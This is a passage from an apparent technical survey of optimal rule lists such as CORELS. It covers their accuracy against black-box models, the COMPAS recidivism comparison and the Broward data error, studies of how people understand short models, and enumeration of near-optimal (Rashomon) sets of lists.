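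TabArena's scores would also make it hard to tell how much accuracy a short list gives up. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how benchmarks support claims of progress, 30 of the 51 tasks have yes/no labels, and TabArena scores them by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A three-rule list gives at most four different scores, so it ties many pairs. For example, a yes/no rule that finds 70% of the positives and flags 30% of the negatives has an AUC of 0.70. A black-box model with smooth scores that makes the same errors at its threshold has an AUC of about 0.77, if the scores in each class follow normal curves of equal width. Its AUC is higher because it ranks cases better, even though its yes/no decisions are equally accurate. The official leaderboard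 then combines the tasks into an Elo rating, as in chess, which mainly reflects how often a model wins rather than by how much.

More direct comparisons give mixed results. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) proposes a method that learns rule sets averaging about seven rules, with at most about four conditions each. By the paper's own accuracy measure, they matched or beat a random forest on seven of 12 data sets and came within 3% of it on the other five. *XNNTab* (2025) proposes a neural network with interpretable features, which beat the ordinary interpretable models on nearly all of its data sets. Logistic regression did as well as the network on one data set, and XGBoost did slightly better than it on several. Both papers promote a new method and use their own selection of data sets, so their averages don't show how much accuracy a short model typically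 loses. The results do show that the loss varies a great deal between data sets.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Researchers who work on interpretable models have an explanation for why such models lose almost no accuracy on some data sets. Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models, and he graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that his grades were for CART, which is only one way of finding a tree. She argues that very sparse models do about as well as black boxes on most tables with noisy outcomes. Her example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from old repair tickets and cable records, in which boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression.

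An outcome is noisy if people with identical features can have different labels. Noise can narrow the accuracy gap between a complex model and a short list. Suppose the complex model is wrong for 5% of cases and the list for 15%, and then chance flips a quarter of the labels. The complex model is now wrong for 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 95% = 27.5% of cases, and the list for 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 85% = 32.5%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to five. In general, flipping a fraction ρ of the labels at random multiplies every gap by 1 − 2ρ. Telling the two models apart on test data now takes more than four times as many records, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

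Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add what happens during learning. They describe four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. A model with error rate L has variance L(1 − L), which rises from 0.048 to 0.199 in the example above as L goes from 5% to 27.5%.
2. Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to true error. The researchers prove a bound on the difference whose main term grows with the square root of the variance divided by the number of records.
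3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added label noise to four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best one. The researchers observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

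A large set of good models is more likely to include a simpler one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises the geometric reason. If the good models fill enough of the complex class, and every complex model has a close match in the simple class, then some simple models must be close to good ones.

The second condition is restrictive because short lists may be poor approximations even on noisy data, for example when the risk depends on a weighted sum of 20 features. Rudin recommends sparse trees and sparse additive models, which resemble explainable boosting machines. She found linear models to be about the best available for the manhole data. The argument makes it likely that a simple and accurate model exists, but that model may not be a list of three rules.

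More data also partly reduces the effect of noise. Under Semenova and colleagues' bound, about four times as many records offset the higher variance in the example, so complex models become learnable again. But the gap still shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ.

### Where a short model costs little and where it costs a lot

A short model is likely to sacrifice almost no accuracy when outcomes depend heavily on events that the features don't record, a few features carry most of the information, and there are thousands of records rather than millions. Predictions about what people will do often meet these conditions. The recidivism data are the best-studied case for rule lists.

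A small model is likely to lose a lot of accuracy when the features nearly determine the label, the pattern needs many conditions, and there are enough records to learn it. On Electricity, Covertype and Higgs, unlimited CART grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes, and its steady gains show how much accuracy a model of eight leaves can miss. Rudin also puts image recognition and language, where neural networks dominate, in this category.

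These are tendencies, and researchers cannot yet use them to predict reliably which model will do better. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which interpretable classifier would win on a data set from its size, number of features, class balance and overlap between classes. Their predictions were rarely better than guessing the average difference. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, found something similar on the 51 TabArena data sets. No property of a data set reliably explained the gaps between neural networks and tree-based models. One property was associated with the lead of foundation models, but it failed to predict that lead on data sets left out of the analysis.

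The practical way to find out how much accuracy a short rule list gives up is to test it and a strong black box on the same held-out records. If a provably optimal list does worse than the black box, the cause could be the candidate antecedents, the length penalty or chance, but not a failed search on the training data. Chance can have a large effect, because with 700 test records and an error rate of 33%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points.

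## The recidivism test: a short rule list against COMPAS

The best-known test of an optimal rule list compares it with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the full formula secret.

*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS outputs a score from 1 to 10, labeled low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). Most of the answers may not affect that score. In a statement quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, Equivant said that only six inputs do, and that the rest describe a person's needs.

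In 2016 ProPublica investigated whether COMPAS scores were biased against black defendants, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores that Broward County gave to 11,757 people before trial in 2013 and 2014, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a person as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Their two-year file has 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

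| | People | Reoffended | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Reoffended among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,214 | 45% | 32% | 37% | 61% |
| Black defendants | 3,696 | 51% | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants | 2,454 | 39% | 23% | 48% | 59% |

The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a medium or high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Overall, COMPAS was correct for 65% of the people in the data.

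### The experiment

Angelino and colleagues asked whether a public model that anyone can read would predict as well as COMPAS. They ran CORELS at λ = 0.005 on the 6,907 people with no missing data, using ten-fold cross-validation. Seven of the ten runs gave the familiar three rules: men aged 18–20, people aged 21–22 with 2–3 priors, and people with more than 3 priors. The other three runs added a fourth rule for people aged 23–25 with 2–3 priors.

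The lists had a mean test accuracy of 0.665 (standard deviation 0.018) across the ten parts, and COMPAS had 0.660 (standard deviation 0.019). The difference amounts to three or four people in each test set of about 692.

The researchers ran eight other methods on the same people, including logistic regression, support vector machines, AdaBoost and random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Accuracy varied far more between test sets than between methods. An advantage of several percentage points would have been visible, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, because the standard error of an accuracy near 0.665 on 6,907 people is about 0.6 percentage points and the researchers used default settings for most of the competitors.

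None of the methods predicted well. About 46% of the people reoffended, so a model that predicts that no one will reoffend is right 54% of the time. The best methods are right about 66% of the time.

An even simpler list did about as well. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and priors, all ten runs returned the same two rules:

- If the person has more than 3 priors, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has 2–3 priors, predict yes.
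- Otherwise, predict no.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got a similar result with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, fitted to seven facts about each defendant. The regression was right 66.6% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A version that used only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost the same as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues point out that a judge would need a calculator to use the regression but not the rule list.

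Dressel and Farid drew more attention with a second claim, that people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, predict recidivism as well as COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that the study made the task easy. Participants saw only facts that matter for risk, learned after each answer whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for being right more than 65% of the time. In a replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, participants were 64% accurate with feedback and 62% without it. But the replication also found that algorithms beat people in three other data sets, so people may match algorithms only in the Broward study. The objections don't apply to the two-feature regression, which involved no participants.

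### The same gaps by race

The short list's errors follow nearly the same racial pattern as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues report that both have much higher false-positive rates for black defendants and higher false-negative rates for white defendants. Yet the list doesn't use race, and when the researchers added race to the candidate antecedents in a separate run, none of the optimal lists included it.

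Their explanation is that black defendants in the Broward data are younger on average and have more past crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A rule such as "more than 3 priors" therefore flags a larger share of black defendants, including among those who will not reoffend. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

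Part of the gap follows from the groups' different reoffending rates. Suppose a tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups, with 61% of flagged people reoffending, and the tool misses 37% of reoffenders in each group. Among 1,000 black defendants in ProPublica's file, 514 reoffend. The tool flags 324 of them, so for 61% of its flags to be right, it must also flag 207 of the 486 who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 43%. Among 1,000 white defendants, 394 reoffend. The tool flags 248 of them and 159 of the 606 who don't, a false-positive rate of 26%. Holsinger and colleagues make the general point that if a tool's flags are equally reliable for two groups that reoffend at different rates, some of its error rates must differ.

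Northpointe defended COMPAS on this ground. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that the scores are equally accurate for both groups, and the last column of the table is consistent with that, at 63% and 59%. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show bias in the tool itself. ProPublica also ran a regression in which black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, priors and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues reply that COMPAS depends nonlinearly on age, and that a regression with a linear term for age can mistake part of that effect for race. ProPublica's published table uses three age bands instead of a linear term, but the bands are wide, so the same error is possible.

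The reoffending rates in this calculation count arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for some of the difference between 51% and 39%, and for some of the difference in priors. Dressel and Farid note that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Neither COMPAS nor a rule list can correct for this, since both learn from the same kind of record.

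Transparency therefore leaves the gaps as they are, but it lets people see which rule produces them and argue about whether a court should use it. Rudin and colleagues regard this as a separate, procedural kind of fairness. They cite Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS inputs. He found the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. With a rule list, he could have worked out the corrected prediction himself.

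A short list also has fewer places for errors. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 1% of the time, a form with 137 answers has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. If only six entries affect the COMPAS score, as Equivant says, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 6%, compared with 3% for a list that needs age, sex and priors. The short list's advantage is therefore much smaller than the length of the questionnaire suggests. Simple public tools can fail too. Rudin and colleagues describe a California defendant who was released after a simple scoring system used a record with a typing error, and who then murdered a bystander.

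### An error in the two-year file

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica built the file. A two-year study should include only people with two years of follow-up, which here means people scored by April 1, 2014. ProPublica applied that cut-off to people who had not reoffended but kept everyone who had. If two people were scored in September 2014 and police arrested only one of them again that winter, the file would include that person and leave out the other.

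The file therefore has 998 recidivists too many. Without them it has 6,216 people, and the recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the results for COMPAS:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "no" | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Reoffended among those flagged | 61% | 52% |
| False-positive rate, black and white defendants | 45% and 23% | 45% and 23% |
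| False-negative rate, black and white defendants | 28% and 48% | 28% and 49% |

The racial gaps remain after the correction. The false-positive rates can't change, because the error affected only recidivists, and the false-negative rates barely change, because the extra recidivists had about the same mix of low and high scores as the others. But COMPAS's accuracy advantage over predicting "no" for everyone drops from about 10 points to 2.

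The CORELS experiment has the same flaw, since its 6,907 people come from the file of 7,214. Correcting it could change the optimal list. The 998 make up about 31% of the recidivists in the file. If they are spread evenly among the recidivists, a group in which 55% reoffended drops to 46% without them, and the best prediction for that group changes from yes to no. The same happens to any group with a share between 50% and 59%. A list learned from the corrected file might have fewer rules or different ones, and its accuracy should be compared with a baseline of 64%. The tie between the list and COMPAS on the uncorrected file is still a valid comparison of two models on the same people, but it is weaker evidence that either is useful.

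### Re-arrest, one county and one cut-off

Another objection is that a new arrest is a poor measure of a new crime. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. The comparison is still a fair test of predicting arrests, because both models are scored on the same outcome. It is much weaker evidence of how well either model predicts crime, so "accuracy" here means accuracy at predicting arrests.

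Critics also object that researchers use the Broward file as a general benchmark without knowing enough about where it came from. It covers one county and two years. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found 3.75% of them wrong. Barenstein adds that 756 people in the full data are missing from the two-year file for no clear reason. A tie between ten methods on such data could be due as much to the limits of the records as to the merits of short lists.

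Practitioners object most to the yes/no test. COMPAS gives ten scores, and Holsinger and colleagues argue that risk tools have purposes beyond predicting a new crime, such as deciding which treatment or supervision a person needs and measuring whether the risk falls over time. A three-rule list does none of this. ProPublica's analysis suggests that a coarser model also ranks people by risk less accurately. Given two defendants, the three bands of COMPAS ranked them correctly 63.6% of the time, and the ten scores 66.4%. Northpointe's own study reported 68%. A list with three rules sorts people into at most four groups, so it probably loses a few points on this measure too. When ProPublica moved the cut-off to count only high scores as positive, the disparity grew, and black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged.

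### Tests beyond the Broward file

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) answer several of these objections in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*. They used data from Broward County and the state of Kentucky, and counted a person as a recidivist only if a new charge led to a conviction. A conviction requires more evidence than an arrest, though it still depends on whom the police arrest. They predicted six kinds of crime (general, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over six months and over two years, for a total of 12 prediction problems. Their models output probabilities, so the results did not depend on a single cut-off.

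Black-box models did not do significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the 12 problems. The interpretable models also generally beat COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a public scoring table that several states use. For general recidivism over two years in Kentucky, the researchers checked two interpretable models for fairness, a table of whole-number points and an explainable boosting machine. Both were approximately *calibrated* for black and white defendants, meaning that people with the same predicted risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Neither model is a rule list, so the study supports simple models for this problem but supports three-rule lists only indirectly.

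Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, and they recommend training locally and updating regularly. CORELS learned from Broward County defendants, while Northpointe designed COMPAS for many jurisdictions and adjusts only the final 1–10 scale to the local population. Some of the list's success against COMPAS may therefore come from local training. Random forests and support vector machines were also trained locally, and they did no better than the list.

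With the features in the Broward file, limiting the model to three rules did not measurably reduce accuracy, though every method was wrong about a third of the time. The questionnaire may contain more predictive information, but the answers are not public, so nobody outside the company can train a model on all 137 of them and test whether it beats a list that needs only age, sex and priors.

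## What people can understand from a short list

The recidivism list predicts about as well as COMPAS, so the argument for using it rests on people being able to understand it. CORELS counts a list's rules but does not measure whether people understand them. The count, K, is a proxy for everything that makes a list easy or hard to use.

A three-rule list lets a defendant work out her own prediction, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with COMPAS. An auditor can check every prediction the list could make, because it depends only on sex, five age bands and four bands of priors, which gives 40 combinations.

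### The reason behind a prediction

Each rule after the first begins with "otherwise", so the reason for a prediction includes the fact that no earlier rule applied. The default rule makes a prediction only when none of the three rules above it applies.

Yu and colleagues define the *explanation size* of a prediction as the number of conditions in the rules up to and including the one that applies, plus one for the label. For the recidivism list, this is 3 for the first rule, 5 for the second, and 6 for both the third rule and the default. The whole list has nine conditions and labels, so explaining a "no" prediction takes two-thirds of them.

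This count is often higher than necessary. A 40-year-old man with five priors gets his "yes" from the third rule, but everyone with more than three priors gets a "yes" from one rule or another, so that fact alone determines his prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva study such *sufficient reasons* in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021). A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are.

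| Person | Rule that applies | Conditions down to that rule | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 19, five priors | First | 2 | More than 3 priors; or aged 18–20 and male |
| Woman, 22, two priors | Second | 4 | Aged 21–23 and 2–3 priors |
| Man, 40, five priors | Third | 5 | More than 3 priors |
| Woman, 40, one prior | Default | 5 | One prior and female; or one prior and aged 40 |

The last woman has only one prior, so the second and third rules don't apply to her. Either her sex or her age is enough to exclude the first rule, so she has two sufficient reasons, each with two facts.

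Her prediction would change to "yes" if she had more than 3 priors, or if she were a man of 18–20, which changes two features. Each of her sufficient reasons includes at least one feature from each of these changes. This is always true, because otherwise the change would alter the prediction while leaving the reason intact, and the reason would not be sufficient.

The reasons in the table are short partly because all three rules predict yes. In the police-stop list with the housing exception, the default predicts "no" for a street stop in Brooklyn without a suspicious object. The sufficient reason for that prediction has three facts: no suspicious object, not on transit property and not in Manhattan. Only the housing rule can be left out, because it also predicts no.

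### Long lists are hard to explain

For long lists, finding a sufficient reason can be hard even for a computer. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva start with a simpler question, whether a given list ever predicts yes. Any logical formula that requires many clauses, such as "p or q or not r", to be true together can be turned into a rule list. Each clause becomes a rule that predicts no when the clause is false, so this one becomes "if not p, not q and r, predict no". The default is yes. The list then predicts yes for some input exactly when some input makes the whole formula true, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

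By a similar argument, they prove that no fast algorithm can find a sufficient reason for every decision list unless P = NP. A fast algorithm does exist for trees, because each path to a leaf gives all the conditions for reaching it. In a list, those conditions also include the failure of every earlier rule.

Finding the reasons for a rule list's predictions was manageable in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used CN2, a greedy program, to train 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules on 72 data sets. With a SAT solver on a laptop, they found every sufficient reason for every record within 30 minutes per list, though on one data set the reasons averaged 15.8 facts. They left out CORELS and similar methods, partly because those methods produce lists with only a couple of rules and too few conditions to be of interest for the study. A person can find the reasons in such a short list by hand, which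 supports the length penalty.

Yu and colleagues measured how much of a model people need for an explanation and compared rule lists with unordered rule sets. The sparse models in the table use a penalty of 0.05 per literal, or 0.05 per rule for CORELS.

| Model | Literals in the model | Literals per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest error-free list | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Smallest error-free rule set | 20.6 | 3.3 |
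| Sparse list (Yu and colleagues) | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Sparse list (CORELS) | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Sparse rule set | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Among error-free models, the lists are half as long as the rule sets, but their explanations are twice as long. A rule in a set can explain a prediction on its own, while an explanation from a list must also include the rules above the one that applies. Among sparse models, the lists are shorter and have shorter explanations, but this comparison is less informative. An empty list has one literal and a list with one single-condition rule has three, so most of these lists had at most one rule. The averages for sparse models also cover different data sets for each program, because the programs finished different numbers of them. The results for error-free models are a better guide to lists of five or ten rules.

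### What happens when people use the models

Counting literals measures how much there is to read, but not how well people read it. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Their 69 respondents were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Respondents' average comprehensibility ratings for 11 trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves. Since a list of length K has K + 1 leaves, this is good evidence that K measures how complicated a small model looks.

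The depth of the leaf people needed was the most important factor when they used a tree to answer a question. In the easiest task, classifying an animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. It did not lead to more mistakes, and about 98% of answers were correct.

Two lists of the same length can take different amounts of effort to read. If the three rules of one list capture 70%, 10% and 10% of the cases and the default gets the rest, a reader checks 1.5 rules per case on average. If the rules capture 10% each and the default gets 70%, the average is 2.7. Both lists have the same penalty in R. Piltaver and colleagues recommend placing the most common cases near the top, but the CORELS objective does not reward this. The six orders of the recidivism rules all have the same score, so the search may return the one that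 takes longest to read.

Piltaver and colleagues also found that people were slower and made more mistakes when checking negated statements than positive ones, and that negation had a larger effect than tree depth or size. A default prediction depends entirely on conditions that do not hold, so it may be the hardest to explain. However, the study tested negation in statements about trees, not lists.

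Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. The participants used unordered rule sets to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to the response time. Each newly defined concept, such as a named combination of symptoms used in the rules, added about 6 seconds. People were faster when the rule spelled out the combination in full, even though this made the line longer.

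On these figures, a reader takes eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two, which matters little to a judge with one case. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded those who failed the practice questions. Questions about whether a changed input would change the result took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than applying the rules, and people got more of them wrong.

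Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. Another 300 people had failed an initial comprehension test. Some participants saw a decision tree of depth two or three that approximated the network, and others saw a table of weights to multiply and add. With the tree visible, participants were right 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine, whereas following the tree exactly would have given 90%. When the researchers hid the tree, accuracy fell to 64% on both. People who had learned from the weights did about equally well with and without them, so rules seem to be easy to read but hard to remember. Trees of depth three were not significantly harder to use than trees of depth two.

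A short list is most useful when the person deciding has it in front of them, and less useful as something to memorise. The wine result may be partly due to the weights suiting wine, where the relationships are closer to linear.

### Understanding a model and using it well

People who can predict what a model will do may still use it badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

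People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The model priced one test apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who did not. The difference mostly disappeared when the apartment came with a note that it was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them.

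A three-rule list contains less to absorb than a formula with dollar amounts, so it may be less distracting. Still, this does not show that a judge with a readable list will notice when it does not fit a defendant. Testing that would require an experiment with judges and rule lists.

### Shorter is not always more convincing

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) disputes the assumption that people prefer simple rules. It distinguishes *comprehensibility*, measured by how few mistakes people make in applying a model, from *plausibility*, how readily people accept the model as an explanation. When λ is high enough, CORELS returns a model that always predicts the majority label, which is perfectly comprehensible but seldom plausible.

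In one study, researchers collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four domains. People did not prefer the shorter rules, and in two domains they weakly preferred longer ones. The researchers relate this to known biases such as the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a combination of facts to be more likely than one of the facts alone.

If people prefer rules with more conditions because of a bias, that is a poor reason to add conditions, though the preference still matters to a hospital that wants its doctors to accept a list. The study is also about the number of conditions in single rules, while λ penalizes the number of rules, so a list with few rules and two conditions in each might suit these readers and still have a low penalty. The penalty is also meant to prevent overfitting, which does not depend on what readers like, and Fürnkranz and colleagues accept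 that learning needs a preference for simplicity for that reason.

Preferences also differ between groups. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read the same loan and fraud-detection rules in four forms and correctly answered 92–100% of questions about the effect of a given condition. Finance and risk professionals most often preferred a rule in words over one with points, while AI researchers chose the point-based forms in 72% of their assessments.

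Instead of using size as a stand-in for comprehension, a model can predict comprehension directly. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people were trained to use trees to identify suspected cancer cases, and presents a model that predicts from a tree's characteristics how well people will understand it. In a second set of experiments, on Crohn's disease, choosing trees with this model significantly improved people's understanding and classification. An exact search could in principle optimise such a measure, but its bounds would need new proofs.

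### Interpretable models or explanations of black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of building a second model to explain a black box. She warns that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

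A model built to explain a black box can replace it if the two agree in every case. If they disagree in some cases, the explanation is wrong in those cases. For example, a rule list that matches a black box for 90% of people wrongly explains the prediction for the other 10%. Even when the two agree, the list may use priors where the black box uses something correlated with priors.

In the wine experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to change one attribute of a wine so that the network's prediction would change. People who had learned from the tree succeeded in 27% of trials, compared with 44% for people who had learned from the weights. The researchers' analysis suggests that the tree's thresholds did not match the network's, so moving a value just past a threshold in the tree often did not change the network's prediction.

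People may still be able to work out an AI's rule when explanations of its decisions contain small errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations were, then asked people to state the rule. 14 people could do so when the explanations were 100% correct and 17 when they were 85% correct, but only 4 could at 70% and 2 at 55%. When CORELS learns a list directly from the outcomes, the list itself makes the predictions, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

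One reply to Rudin is that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Lipton's 2016 argument that the term is ill-defined, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues agree that researchers often conflate simplicity, trust and the ability to predict what a model will do. This is a good objection to calling a model interpretable without saying what the word means. It is weaker against specific claims that anyone can test, such as that a defendant can compute her own prediction from the list.

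Whether interpretable models are less accurate depends on the data. In predicting recidivism in Broward County, any loss of accuracy was too small to detect.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models secret. A competitor could copy a three-rule list in a minute, so a vendor cannot sell it the way Equivant sells COMPAS. That may explain why private companies rarely offer such lists, but it gives a court no reason to prefer the secret model. Several states already use a public scoring table. Secrecy is easier to justify where people can adapt to the rules. Fraudsters can use a published fraud rule to avoid detection, whereas a defendant can't change his age or his past convictions.

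### What a readable list leaves unexplained

A rule list is hard to understand if its features mean little to the reader. Piltaver and colleagues showed respondents the same kind of tree with meaningful names and with arbitrary names for its attributes and classes. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents favored the meaningful names by 1.54 on average, a larger effect than that of any improvement to the tree's layout. Rules about unnamed outputs of a neural network would be as short as rules about age and prior offenses, but almost useless to a reader.

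Features that a language model extracts from text are harder to check. A condition like "the police report describes a threat" is easy to read, but a black-box model determines whether it holds for a given report. A defendant could check how the list used that answer, but would have to read the report to verify the answer itself.

Even with clear features, a list explains a prediction, not what causes the outcome. In the Broward data, people with more than 3 priors have a higher rate of new charges, but the list doesn't establish that the priors lead to the charges. If a court sealed two of a man's five convictions, his prediction could change from yes to no without any change in his likely behaviour.

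## Many lists that are almost as good

A certificate of optimality proves that no list scores below the minimum. It leaves open how many lists reach that minimum or come close to it. The *near-optimal set* contains every list with

R ≤ R* + θ

where R* is the lowest score and θ is a margin that the user chooses. Researchers also call it the *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many papers set the margin as a percentage of R* instead. If the best list scores 0.345, a margin of 3% means θ is about 0.01.

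In the 100-record example at λ = 0.06, the four lists that tie at 0.12 each use either the two conjunctions that predict 0 or the two that predict 1, in either order. Setting θ = 0.06 adds 96 error-free lists with three rules. All 100 lists give the same prediction for every possible record, so the number of lists in a near-optimal set can overstate how much their predictions differ.

At λ = 0.20, the four error-free lists and "if c, predict 1; otherwise, predict 0" are all optimal, with a score of 0.40. The list with c has one rule and makes 20 errors. It shares no feature with the other lists, which use a and b, and gives a different prediction for 20 of the 100 records. Someone who saw only one of the five lists would conclude that the features missing from it are irrelevant.

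### Listing the whole set

CORELS skips most near-optimal lists because it discards a prefix once its lower bound reaches the best score found so far. To list them all, a program can first find R*, then search again and discard a prefix only when its bound exceeds the fixed threshold R* + θ.

The bounds that count permanent and unavoidable errors still work with the new threshold. The permutation bound fails, because a worse order of the same rules may still be good enough. The support bound becomes weaker, since the deletion argument now requires each rule in a near-optimal list to classify at least a fraction λ − θ of the records correctly, instead of λ. Once θ reaches λ, the support bound excludes nothing, which is why some of the 96 three-rule lists have a last rule that changes no prediction.

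Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, built such a search, CorelsEnum, and ran it on the Broward County data. They apply the margin to the error rate instead of R and cap list length. The program tries both labels for every rule and outputs each list whose error is within the margin of an optimal list's. It searches depth-first and keeps only the current prefix in memory, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of lists it finds.

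With 64 candidate antecedents and at most two rules plus the default, there are 64² × 2³ = 32,768 possible lists. At a margin of 15 percentage points, CorelsEnum listed 23,354 of them in 1,058 seconds. An earlier method by Hara and Ishihata runs CORELS repeatedly, each time forbidding one antecedent from a list it has already found. It produced 40 lists in 6,021 seconds.

This is a small test, and the 23,354 lists are 71% of all the lists allowed. CORELS would score every allowed list in well under a second, so most of the running time probably comes from the Python implementation. Allowing three rules would give about 4 million lists, and Mata and colleagues leave these longer lists to future work.

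The 15-point margin is also too wide to be useful. The optimal list is wrong for 34.8% of the training records, and predicting no for everyone is wrong for 44.8%. When the margin rises from 9 to 10 points, the set grows from 5,679 to 11,446 lists because it now includes lists that are no better than predicting no for everyone.

Mata and colleagues count the lists by producing every one. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) estimates the count for unordered rule sets when there are too many to list. The program flips a coin for each candidate rule and keeps only the rule sets that contain, say, an even number of the rules that came up heads. Each such condition removes about half of the near-optimal sets. The program adds conditions until few enough sets remain to list, then doubles the number remaining once for each condition. If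 30 rule sets remain after 12 conditions, the estimate is 30 × 2¹² = 122,880. The median of about 100 such estimates is within a chosen factor of the true count with 95% probability.

The program can draw nearly uniform random samples in the same way, by picking one of the survivors at random. Ciaperoni and colleagues leave rule lists to future work. Their conditions depend only on which rules a model contains, so a version for lists would also have to distinguish between different orders of the same rules.

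### Near-optimal sets of trees

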